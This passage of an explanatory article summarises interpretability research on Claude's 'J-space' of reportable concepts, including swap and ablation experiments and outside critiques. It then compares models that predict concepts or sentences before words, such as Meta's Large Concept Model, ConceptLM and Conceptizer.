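Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model always does before it calculates its logits. The result is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens are words that the hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later, in an average context. Each row of the matrix W J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token, which serves as its concept direction.

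Suppose a model's hidden states have three numbers, and its stored list for "spider" is (1, 0, 0). The J-lens vector for "spider" is then the first row of J, the Jacobian averaged over many texts. If that row is (1, 2, 0) in one text and (1, 0, 0) in another, the average is (1, 1, 0). Over a thousand texts, an effect of 2 that occurred in only one would shrink to 0.002, while an effect of 1 that occurred in all of them would stay at 1. Averaging therefore keeps the model's general disposition to say a word and nearly removes effects specific to one context.

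Two older methods are the logit lens, which skips J and applies W directly to a middle-layer state, and the tuned lens, which trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On a question that required the model to think of Mars and answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments in the earlier of these layers. Methods trained to predict the answer tend to skip the steps that lead to it, and the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model.

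### The J-space and its limit

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its hidden states have numbers, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any hidden state. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many words may contribute. The J-space at a given layer contains every state of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with no c below zero

where the v's are the J-lens vectors of any k tokens, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two states built from 25 words each may need 50 words. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest is whatever remains after subtracting it.

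The team chose the limit of 25 by rebuilding hidden states from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. In the middle layers, this typically happened at about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five active words may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the top of the ranking filled with animals, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. When the list switched to colours, most of the animals dropped out of the top of the ranking after one word.

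The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. The experiments therefore mostly use layers from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model.

### From spider to ant

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction at every position, and the most likely answer changed to "6".

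To see how a swap works, suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) for "ant", and the hidden state is (3, 4, 5). The state contains 3 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", because

3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 0)

Exchanging the two amounts gives

1 × (1, 1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 4, 0)

The new state is therefore (1, 4, 5). The third number stays at 5, so the swap preserves any information that does not lie along the two directions.

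A swap can also change a plan. Claude completed "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the J-lens already listed "fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned word also affected the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning".

The team tested 50 questions that each required one unstated step, and replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

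Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer. If the "spider" swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

### A small part of each concept does most of the work

The J-lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so we would expect changing them to change the output. A harder test is whether other directions that carry the same concept work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors without the J-lens. They averaged the model's hidden states for prompts about each concept, subtracted an average for other concepts, and split each resulting vector into its J-space part and the rest.

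In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. The other test used two-step questions and a different set of vectors, and there the J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent.

| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item reaches the top five | Two-step questions: new answer comes first |
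|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the team scaled all the changes to the same size, so the J-space part's stronger effect was not due to a larger change. Later layers could also read the rest of the vector and write the concept back into the J-space. When the team prevented this (last row), most of the remaining effect disappeared.

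A concept, as defined here, must also be available to many operations. To test this, the team replaced "France" with "China" in the hidden states for several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the correct answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore strong for countries but weak for small numbers, which the model may represent along directions that the J-lens misses.

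In the middle layers, MLPs also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads seemed to specialise in copying J-space contents to later positions. When the team disabled the top 1 percent of these heads, 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens words remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 percent when they disabled random heads. Yet the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. Much of what the J-space contains therefore has little effect on ordinary next-token prediction.

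### A Spanish passage labelled as French

To find out when the model relies on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages whose language was obvious but never named. They swapped the "Spanish" and "French" vectors at the positions of the question.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
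| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the team inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required the model to report the language or infer something from it, but it had little effect on the model's ability to continue the text or notice a foreign sentence. The model could therefore write Spanish while naming the language as French. The J-lens listed the language's name about equally often in every kind of task, so the name was present even when the model did not rely on it.

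The swap covered only the question, and the passage was still in Spanish, so the model may have continued in Spanish by reading the language directly from the passage's words. That would be consistent with the team's interpretation that fluent continuation does not depend on the label in the J-space, but the result does not show that the model had lost every internal sign of Spanish.

A second experiment involved line length. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, which requires some record of how many characters fit on a line. While it did this, the J-lens listed almost no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But the same swap changed Claude's answers to questions about line length. Its answer for the length of a line changed from "46" to "65", and its answer for the first letter of that number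 changed from "F" to "S".

The model seems to keep the count in one form for breaking lines and to put it in the J-space when a question requires it. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish text, because the J-space held hardly any trace of a number to swap.

### Fourteen tasks without the active concepts

The broadest test removed whatever concepts were active instead of swapping a chosen pair. At each position, across a range of layers, the team found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the hidden state's component along each. They spared the vectors for tokens that the original model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could have stopped the model from saying an answer it had already worked out. Light, medium and heavy ablation covered different ranges of layers.

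Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less. Where they changed, the model still wrote plausible sentences but no longer seemed to use the context. For example, it could no longer use a botanist's nationality to predict the text after a species name, and predicted a more generic continuation instead.

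| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Scores fell well below those of undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
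| Much smaller loss with written steps than without | Arithmetic word problems, tested both ways |

Writing out the steps protects arithmetic from ablation because the model can read an intermediate result from the text instead of holding it in its hidden states. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the model has to add 4 and 17, double the result and add 7 before it produces the next token. The J-lens showed these steps in Opus 4.5, where the top-ranked number was 21 at first, 42 several layers later and 49 in the last layers. If the model writes "21", ablation does not erase the number from the text, and the model only has to double it in the next step.

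A model whose active concepts are suppressed may be able to solve a problem when it writes out its reasoning but not when it has to answer without writing out the steps. An experimenter who tested only written reasoning could miss this loss of ability.

### Why the line does not fall between language and concepts

With its J-space ablated, the model could still answer exam questions and find the odd one out, but it got worse at translating sentences and writing sonnets. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the J-space contained concepts and the rest of the model handled language. Exam questions require knowledge of the world, and finding the odd one out requires comparing what words mean, while translation and sonnet writing are linguistic tasks.

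Gurnee and colleagues instead distinguish automatic from flexible processing. In their account, a model can classify a sentence or continue a text using well-practised computations that connect particular inputs to particular outputs. It needs the J-space to pass a concept to an operation that the context has specified. Translation fits this account because the model has to express a sentence's meaning in another language. Writing a sonnet also fits, because the model has to keep track of a subject and a rhyme scheme over many lines.

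Suppressing the active concepts impairs some factual recall but not all of it. Anthropic's summary of the study lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, and the results on exam questions support this. But scores on trivia questions, which also test facts, dropped sharply. One difference is that the exam questions list the correct answer among the options, while trivia questions require the model to produce it. Many trivia questions also combine several clues. The fourteen tasks therefore show that single-step recall survives in some forms, but not that it survives in general.

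The rule that spared likely next tokens may also have helped the model on the simpler tasks. The concept that matters most in a one-step question is often the answer, which the rule tended to protect. Two-step questions also depend on an intermediate concept, which could still be suppressed.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks that failed were harder. The tasks that survived mostly ask the model to choose or copy a short answer, while many of those that failed require it to generate text, where mistakes can accumulate. One of the team's smaller experiments provides some evidence against this explanation. Claude was given a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it described or a different country. Ablating "France" in the earlier middle layers barely affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to wrongly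 answer "France" in the second. Both tasks required only the name of a country, and ablating a different country had a smaller effect. The second task may still have been harder, though, because the model had to avoid the obvious answer.

The results on the fourteen tasks are also only half of a double dissociation. Ablating the J-space impaired flexible tasks and spared fluency, but the study included no ablation with the opposite effect. Han and colleagues found both halves of a related pattern when they disrupted neurons for grammar and for reasoning, but they used different models and a different method.

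The term "automatic" may also be circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic processing in a model as whatever does not depend on the J-space. By that definition, ablating the J-space could not impair an automatic task. The claim that automatic tasks survive ablation would be more informative if researchers could predict which tasks will fail, but the team acknowledge that they cannot yet do this for an arbitrary task.

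### Concepts outside the J-space

The ablated model kept most of what it represents about each concept. More than 90 percent of the variance of a typical concept vector lies outside the J-space, and in experiments the model could use some of this information. When it had to continue a story set in the past, it chose a suitable verb even though "past" never appeared in the J-lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. A separate test used a probe for past tense with its J-space part removed. The probe's reading still rose by about six standard deviations on real past-tense sentences.

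A model that writes fluently without the J-space is therefore still using concepts. It may use a form of the concept that lets it choose a verb but not answer a question about time. The study is therefore evidence about how widely a concept is available within a model, and only indirect evidence about whether a model could write fluently without any concepts.

The J-lens covers only single tokens, which leaves a further gap. "Photosynthesis" and "blackmail" are longer than one token for Claude, so the lens could list only fragments such as "phot" and "black". The team tried to cover longer words with a template lens. They had Claude write passages that stop just before a certain word, averaged the hidden states at the end, and compared the average with those for other words. This gave directions for about 12,700 words. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the "Tchaikovsky"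 direction with the "Beethoven" one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the names' first tokens could not do this. But the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and the fourteen-task ablation used only single-token vectors.

Even a complete list of words would leave out how the concepts fit together. Dawlah and colleagues ran into the same limit when they looked for roles in the J-space. Ablating individual words therefore does not test everything a model may need to represent an event.

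### A replication in an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing but regards the J-space as only an approximation of it. He and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts instead of 1,000.

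The replication had mixed results. Swapping the item a model was about to name had a weak but positive effect. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words gave results similar to Anthropic's, and a test of associations looked promising despite poor scores. The tests of rhyming and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could explain these failures.

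On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept at first seemed to have some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", then swapping France for China changes the answer without a second step of reasoning. He considers this explanation unlikely for Claude, where the intermediate swap was more effective in the middle layers. But it could still explain the Qwen results, so they give little independent support for the spider-and-ant result.

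Nanda also expects errors in the J-lens to matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and a swap may add noise along with the new concept. If the J-lens misses much of the model's true working memory, the model may have still been able to do some tasks because the concepts it needed were still there. Nanda's review does not report a repeat of the fourteen-task ablation, so the clearest evidence for fluency without the J-space still comes from experiments on Claude.

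### Is the result built into the method?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). He argues that the J-lens measures how easily an internal state can affect a report, so it will naturally find states that the model can report. He adds that such states would almost certainly play a part in reasoning, and that the simpler logit lens finds much of the same structure.

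This objection is strongest against the experiments on naming, because the method was likely to find that changing "soccer" to "rugby" changes the sport a model names. The objection is less convincing against the contrast between tasks. The definition of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that replacing "Spanish" with "French" will change the author a model names but leave its Spanish prose alone, or that ablation will impair analogies but spare judgements of grammar.

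Hoel also questions the division of the model into early, middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the boundary between the middle and late layers partly after seeing the results, and that the transitions are more gradual in some models. An outside analysis of several open models found no sharp division into three, though Hoel treats it as preliminary. Nanda's team also found less distinct groups of layers in Qwen. These findings weaken the claim that models in general have a special set of layers for flexible concepts, but they don't change the results of the swaps in Claude.

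The J-space may also not be a single mechanism. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, Butlin and colleagues point out that concepts for arithmetic and for creative writing might affect the model through separate mechanisms and appear together in the J-lens only because both make certain words more likely later. The attention heads that copy J-space contents are evidence against this possibility, but Butlin and colleagues find that evidence inconclusive because it rests on averages over many words. Separate mechanisms would be harder for an engineer to remove or replace than a single component.

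### Comparison with the brain

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, but the team take no position on whether Claude has experiences. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work mostly on their own, and a workspace of limited capacity makes selected information available to all of them. In the same collection of commentaries, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see several parallels in the J-space, including its small capacity, wide influence and role in flexible tasks.

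Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about ignition, the sudden change by which information enters the brain's workspace. After they raised this point, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]." In early layers, the hidden states varied smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the J-space's limits are like those of the human workspace.

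Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on experiments in which animals learn to connect two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, it would separate automatic from flexible processing within a single task, where the kinds of answer required differ less than they do between separate tasks.

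The brain's workspace and the model's J-space work by considerably different mechanisms. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. To think for longer, the model has to write text and read it back. Dehaene and Naccache also expect the brain's workspace to use dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents.

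Another difference is that the J-space consists entirely of directions tied to tokens, while the human workspace can contain images and planned movements. S.A. and P.R. could judge pictured events although they had lost most of their grammar. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is tied to tokens because a language model can act only by producing them, and predict that a model able to generate images could develop a visual part of its workspace. But the J-lens can find only directions tied to tokens, so Claude may also have flexible concepts that no single word expresses.

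## Models that predict ideas before words

Claude's J-space developed during training, without anyone designing it. Some researchers instead design models with separate components, one that selects the content of a text and another that puts it into words. LeCun's proposal for a separate world model is one argument for this design, and several teams have built versions for text.

The components of such a system can be less separate than they look in a diagram. The content component may have learned only from text, and the writing component may have its own knowledge of the subject. The two may also depend on each other so closely that neither works if the other is replaced.

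Developers also use "concept" for different things, including a whole sentence, a block of four tokens and a set of synonyms. None of these is necessarily a concept in the sense used here.

### One vector per sentence

In December 2024, a team at Meta introduced the Large Concept Model (LCM), which predicts a text one sentence at a time. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, describe three steps:

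1. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence so far into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is always the same.
2. The LCM reads these vectors and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
3. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words.

Meta's researchers had already trained SONAR, largely by having it translate 200 languages into and out of English, so a sentence and its translation have similar vectors. SONAR's encoder and decoder stay fixed while the LCM learns. The LCM works only with sentence vectors, so it never handles individual words, and its input doesn't specify which language the decoder will write in. It ends a text by predicting a vector close to the one for the sentence "End of text."

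### Why predicting one vector fails

Nobody can list every possible sentence and give each a probability, as an ordinary language model does with tokens, so the simplest LCM just outputs a single vector x̂. Training reduces its squared distance from the vector x of the sentence that really came next:

‖x̂ − x‖²

Suppose a story has reached "The doctor opened the envelope." The next sentence is equally likely to give good news, represented by the vector (1, 0), or bad news, represented by (0, 1). If a model always predicts good news, its squared distance from the actual sentence's vector is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 1. If it predicts the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the squared distance is always 0.5. Training to minimise this distance therefore pushes the model towards the midpoint, even though the midpoint may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

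Barrault and colleagues found signs of this problem in models with 1.6 billion parameters. On short stories, the simple LCM's vectors were an average distance of 0.177 from the correct ones, compared with 0.233 for the team's best alternative. But when the team decoded the vectors into sentences and encoded those sentences again, the simple model's distance rose to 0.237, while the alternative's barely changed, at 0.231. The simple model had been predicting points that did not match real sentences. After further training on story writing, the simple model's stories scored 0.48 on an automatic measure of coherence that runs from 0 to 1.

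### How diffusion settles on one sentence

The more successful versions use diffusion, a technique common in image generators. In training, the researchers mix the vector x₀ of a real sentence with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, where α_t² + σ_t² = 1

The model learns to recover x₀ from the noisy vector and the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over 40 steps.

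Each guess is still an average, but sentences that fit the current noisy vector count for more. In the example with the envelope, if the noisy vector is (a, b), the best guess gives good news a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(a − b)/σ²))

Suppose the noisy vector is (0.90, 0.10). The model makes its guess, calculates how much of the vector must be noise, and mixes the guess with a smaller share of that noise to get the next vector.

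| α (signal) | σ (noise) | Noisy vector | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.68, 0.32) |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | (0.91, 0.19) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | (0.92, 0.18) | (1.00, 0.00) |

The small initial lean towards good news grows until the model's prediction is clearly good news. Different random noise could have led to bad news, but the model would rarely predict something halfway between good and bad news.

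The two diffusion versions scored 0.94 and 0.97 for coherence. Barrault and colleagues also tried splitting each vector into a series of 64 codes and predicting the codes instead, which gave scores of 0.70 and 0.85. A small ordinary language model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the same data, scored 0.98.

### Comparison with ordinary models of the same size

The team then trained a diffusion LCM with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or about 142 billion sentences. They compared it with three ordinary language models of similar size, using ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording follows a reference text.

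| Task | LCM | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles | 36.5 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Summarise XSum news articles | 23.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 18.2 |
| Shorten long documents to a tenth | 29.4 | 42.9 | 25.0 | 29.3 |
| Expand CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 30.9 | 37.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 |

The LCM did slightly better on short summaries, but worse on other measures. A classifier that estimates whether sentences are acceptable English gave its CNN and Daily Mail summaries 0.77, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for the ordinary models. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such classifiers may give higher scores to text from language models, since the human-written summaries scored only 0.85. That doesn't explain the LCM's score of 0.68 on XSum, because the human summaries there scored 0.99.

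The LCM also scored lowest on whether its summaries captured the main ideas. It scored 0.46 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the ordinary models scored 0.56 to 0.69, and 0.28 on XSum, where they scored 0.45 to 0.66. This is a more serious weakness than clumsy wording, because the LCM itself selects the content.

The LCM's results in other languages are better evidence for the design. It had trained only on English text, yet it could summarise news in dozens of languages because SONAR handled the reading and writing. Across six languages that Llama officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. Almost all of that lead came from English, and both models averaged about 19.5 in the other five languages. Matching Llama there is still impressive, because the LCM had never trained on those languages. What it learned about summarising in English carried over to text in Hindi or Thai.

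Some of the LCM's weaknesses come from SONAR. A small error in a vector can change the meaning of the decoded sentence, especially when the sentence contains a link, a reference or a number. Sentences longer than about 250 characters also cause problems. SONAR learned mostly from short sentences and their translations, and its training placed sentences with the same meaning close together but did not arrange the space to make the next sentence easier to predict. But a text has far fewer sentences than tokens, so by the team's calculations the LCM needs less computation than an ordinary model for long texts, unless the sentences are very short.

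A direct successor, *SONAR-LLM* (2025), keeps the sentence vectors but drops diffusion. It still predicts a vector for each sentence, but it is trained to maximize the likelihood of the words in the text, as an ordinary language model is. Its models have 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters and write text of competitive quality.

### Next-concept prediction with a list of codes

Other successors predict units smaller than a sentence and do so inside an ordinary language model. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConceptLM, in which a concept is a summary of four consecutive tokens.

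The first layers of ConceptLM turn tokens into hidden states as usual, and the model averages these states in groups of four. It cuts each average into segments and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 stored codes. With 12 segments, as in the smallest GPT-2 version, there are 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible combinations. Each combination represents a concept, so the model doesn't need to store every concept separately.

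Two extra layers read the averages so far and predict the next one. For each segment, they produce a weighted sum of the 64 codes. The model adds this prediction to the hidden states that it uses for the coming tokens, and the remaining layers predict the tokens themselves. Training combines three penalties:

L = L_NTP + L_NCP + L_VQ

L_NTP is the usual penalty for next-token prediction. L_NCP is the squared distance between the predicted average and the real one, and L_VQ keeps the codes close to the averages they stand for.

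Because it uses squared distance, ConceptLM can also predict a blend of several possible continuations, as the simplest LCM did. But the blend only guides the later layers, which still have information about all the earlier tokens and give every possible next token a probability. They can therefore choose one continuation even when the predicted concept lies between two.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of ConceptLM from scratch with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Extra layers might help any model, so they also added two layers to the ordinary models used for comparison. They also compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, an earlier model that predicts upcoming context without a list of codes. At the largest size, average accuracy on nine tasks was 45.1 percent for ConceptLM, 43.5 percent for the ordinary model with extra layers, and 45.0 percent for ContextLM. ContextLM was slightly better at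 predicting text, with an average perplexity of 25.9 compared with ConceptLM's 26.4. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from predicting at a coarser level, and the list of codes adds little.

The team also added concept layers to Llama 3.1 8B and trained the resulting model on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6 percent on four tests, compared with 47.2 percent for a model with two extra ordinary layers and 47.5 percent for the original Llama given the same further training. The clearer benefit at this size was speed. Training took 71 hours, compared with 80 for the model with extra ordinary layers, because the concept layers process a quarter as many positions.

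Better predictions don't show that the codes represent concepts. Groups of four tokens can start or end in the middle of a phrase, and the codes have no names. A researcher looking for the concept of a river among them would have to run the same kinds of tests as on any other hidden state. A layer of named concepts goes a step further and lets people see what each number stands for.

### Training on words with the same meaning

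A third approach changes the training target without adding a component to the model. If a text says "mother" and the model predicts "mom", ordinary training penalises the model as though it had predicted an unrelated word. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (*Beyond Tokens*, EACL 2026) instead rewarded Llama-3-8B for predicting any noun in a set of synonyms or broader terms, which they took from the dictionary database WordNet or from another language model.

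One of their methods averages the logarithms of the probabilities of all the words in the set. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, take the logarithm of the total probability instead:

- Average of logarithms: −(1/n) [log p(t₁) + … + log p(t_n)]
- Logarithm of the total: −log [p(t₁) + … + p(t_n)]

Suppose the model has to complete "this sticker can be" and gives "placed" a probability of 0.6 and "put" a probability of 0.1. If the actual next word is "put", the ordinary penalty is 3.3 bits. Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities gives a penalty of 2.0 bits, and taking the logarithm of their total gives 0.5. If the model changed both probabilities to 0.35, the averaged penalty would drop to 1.5 bits and the penalty based on the total would stay at 0.5. Averaging therefore pushes the model to treat the words as equally likely, while using the total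 lets it keep a preference.

The choice of synonyms also matters. Iyer and colleagues give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", but a model that learns to use these words interchangeably may become less accurate about what somebody baked.

Iyer and colleagues report that their concept models outperformed ordinary training on all seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence because they tried 32 concept models but only eight models with matched ordinary training, so the best concept model had more chances to win by luck. The best scores were also close on several benchmarks and tied on hate speech. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an ordinary model scored 87.2 percent, higher than almost all the concept models.

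Zhang and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using stronger controls. They included verbs and adjectives as well as nouns, and drew the synonyms from each model's own likely next words. Models trained with these synonyms produced sentence vectors that matched people's judgements of similarity better than those of ordinarily trained models. They also did better than models trained with random word sets, so the benefit did not come just from spreading the training target over several words. Scores improved on science questions but not on common-sense questions.

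In October 2026, Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, replaced these sets with a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts, each a list of words that can replace one another in some contexts. The model shares each token's probability equally among the concepts that the token belongs to:

p(concept) = Σ p(token) / (number of concepts the token belongs to)

The sum covers every token in the concept. In one example, Llama gave "safety" a probability of 32 percent after "practice the following sun". Because "safety" belongs to nine concepts, it contributed 3.6 percentage points to each. One of those concepts, which also contains "protection" and "security", had a total probability of 5.2 percent. Its training target was 68.7 percent, so training strongly raised the concept's probability.

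Across nine models, Conceptizer improved scores on science questions by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points over ordinary further training. The smallest Llama became worse at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 19.3 instead of 17.9. When Zheng and Shani put the extra weight on the original word alone, scores on the tasks were comparable. The improvement may therefore come more from emphasising certain content words than from grouping words by meaning, though Conceptizer did give synonyms more probability.

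### A model of the phone market

*The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) separates content from fluency most literally. The "brain" is a small model of the smartphone market, and the "mouth" is GPT-2 with its parameters fixed. Niimi chose an old, weak language model because a stronger one might already contain so much information about phones that nobody could tell what the market model had added.

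The market model is a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns an energy to every combination of features. Lower energy means a more probable combination. With one layer of hidden units h and visible features v, the energy is

E(v, h) = −vᵀWh − bᵀv − cᵀh

W contains the connection strengths, and b and c adjust how readily each unit switches on. Niimi's version has a second hidden layer. Its 160 visible features include a phone's brand, its price range, the customer's rating and whether the customer has bought before.

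Suppose there is one hidden unit, b and c are zero, and the connections are 2 for Apple, 1 for a premium price and −3 for an entry-level price. When the hidden unit is on, a premium Apple phone has an energy of −3 and an entry-level one has an energy of 1. When it is off, both have an energy of 0. The probability of a combination is proportional to the sum of e^(−E) over the hidden unit's two settings, which is 21.1 for the premium phone and 1.4 for the entry-level one. The model therefore assigns the premium phone about 15 times the probability of the entry-level one.

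Niimi trained the market model on about 53,000 Amazon reviews and their accompanying data. Niimi then trained an adapter, another small network, to convert the market model's hidden activity into 16 vectors that GPT-2 receives before its written prompt. Niimi compared the system with three alternatives on 500 held-out reviews.

| System | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Similarity to the real review |
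|---|---|---|
| Market model, adapter and fixed GPT-2 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| Features sent straight to the adapter | 3.52 | 0.39 |
| Fixed GPT-2 with an example in its prompt | 3.59 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 retrained on reviews | 4.74 | 0.40 |

The most informative comparison is with features sent straight to the adapter, because that setup removes only the market model. The modest difference suggests that the market model organises the data usefully. The retrained GPT-2 had badly overfitted the training reviews, so it is a poor measure of what an ordinary language model could do.

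The market model had also learned which combinations of brand and price are unusual. Changing an Apple phone from a middle price to an entry-level one raised the energy by 7.4 percent, while the same change for minor brands lowered it by 1.0 percent. To test control over the text, Niimi changed a customer's rating from five stars to one. The average sentiment of the generated reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.85 to about zero, and the distribution of scores resembled that of real one-star reviews. Changing the price or the brand hardly affected sentiment.

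This is good evidence that the rating affected the writing through the market model. The price and brand tests are weaker because they show only that sentiment stayed the same, not that the reviews described a cheaper phone or a different brand. The prompt that Niimi prints also gives GPT-2 the product's name, price and average rating. This contradicts the claim that GPT-2 never sees such features and that all differences in content come from the market model. But the prompt doesn't include the individual customer's rating, so it doesn't explain the change in sentiment.

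Niimi claims that no language model alone could provide such specific interventions. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on Claude count against this, because they changed the concept in an answer without changing the answer's language. A separate market model does make the setting easier to find, because its features have known meanings from the start.

### How far the parts come apart

| System | What the content part learned from | What the writing part knows | Replacing one part |
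|---|---|---|---|
| LCM | Vectors of English sentences | The words and grammar of many languages | Works if the new encoder or decoder uses the same vectors |
| ConceptLM | The same text as the writing part | Everything its token layers learned | Requires retraining |
| Conceptizer and similar training | No separate part | Everything the model learned | Not possible |
| Niimi's system | Mostly data about products and customers | Everything GPT-2 learned from web text | Requires retraining the adapter |

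The LCM has the cleanest boundary between predicting ideas and producing words. Its decoder receives one vector and no earlier sentences, so it can't infer what should happen next in a story. But SONAR can usually restore a sentence nearly word for word from its vector, so the vector records much of the wording as well as the meaning. The LCM therefore predicts something closer to a compressed sentence than to a pure idea. The decoder may also correct a faulty prediction by turning it into the nearest plausible sentence.

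Niimi's system is the only one whose content part learned mainly from something other than running text, though some of its features come from customers' earlier reviews. GPT-2 still contributes its own knowledge. Without the market model, it wrote about iPhone chips and operating systems in a review of a Samsung phone, and some of its statements were wrong. Niimi expects that an engineer could replace either GPT-2 or the market model by retraining only the adapter, but did not test this. A new language model would also contribute what it had learned about phones, and a more knowledgeable one might contradict the market model more convincingly.

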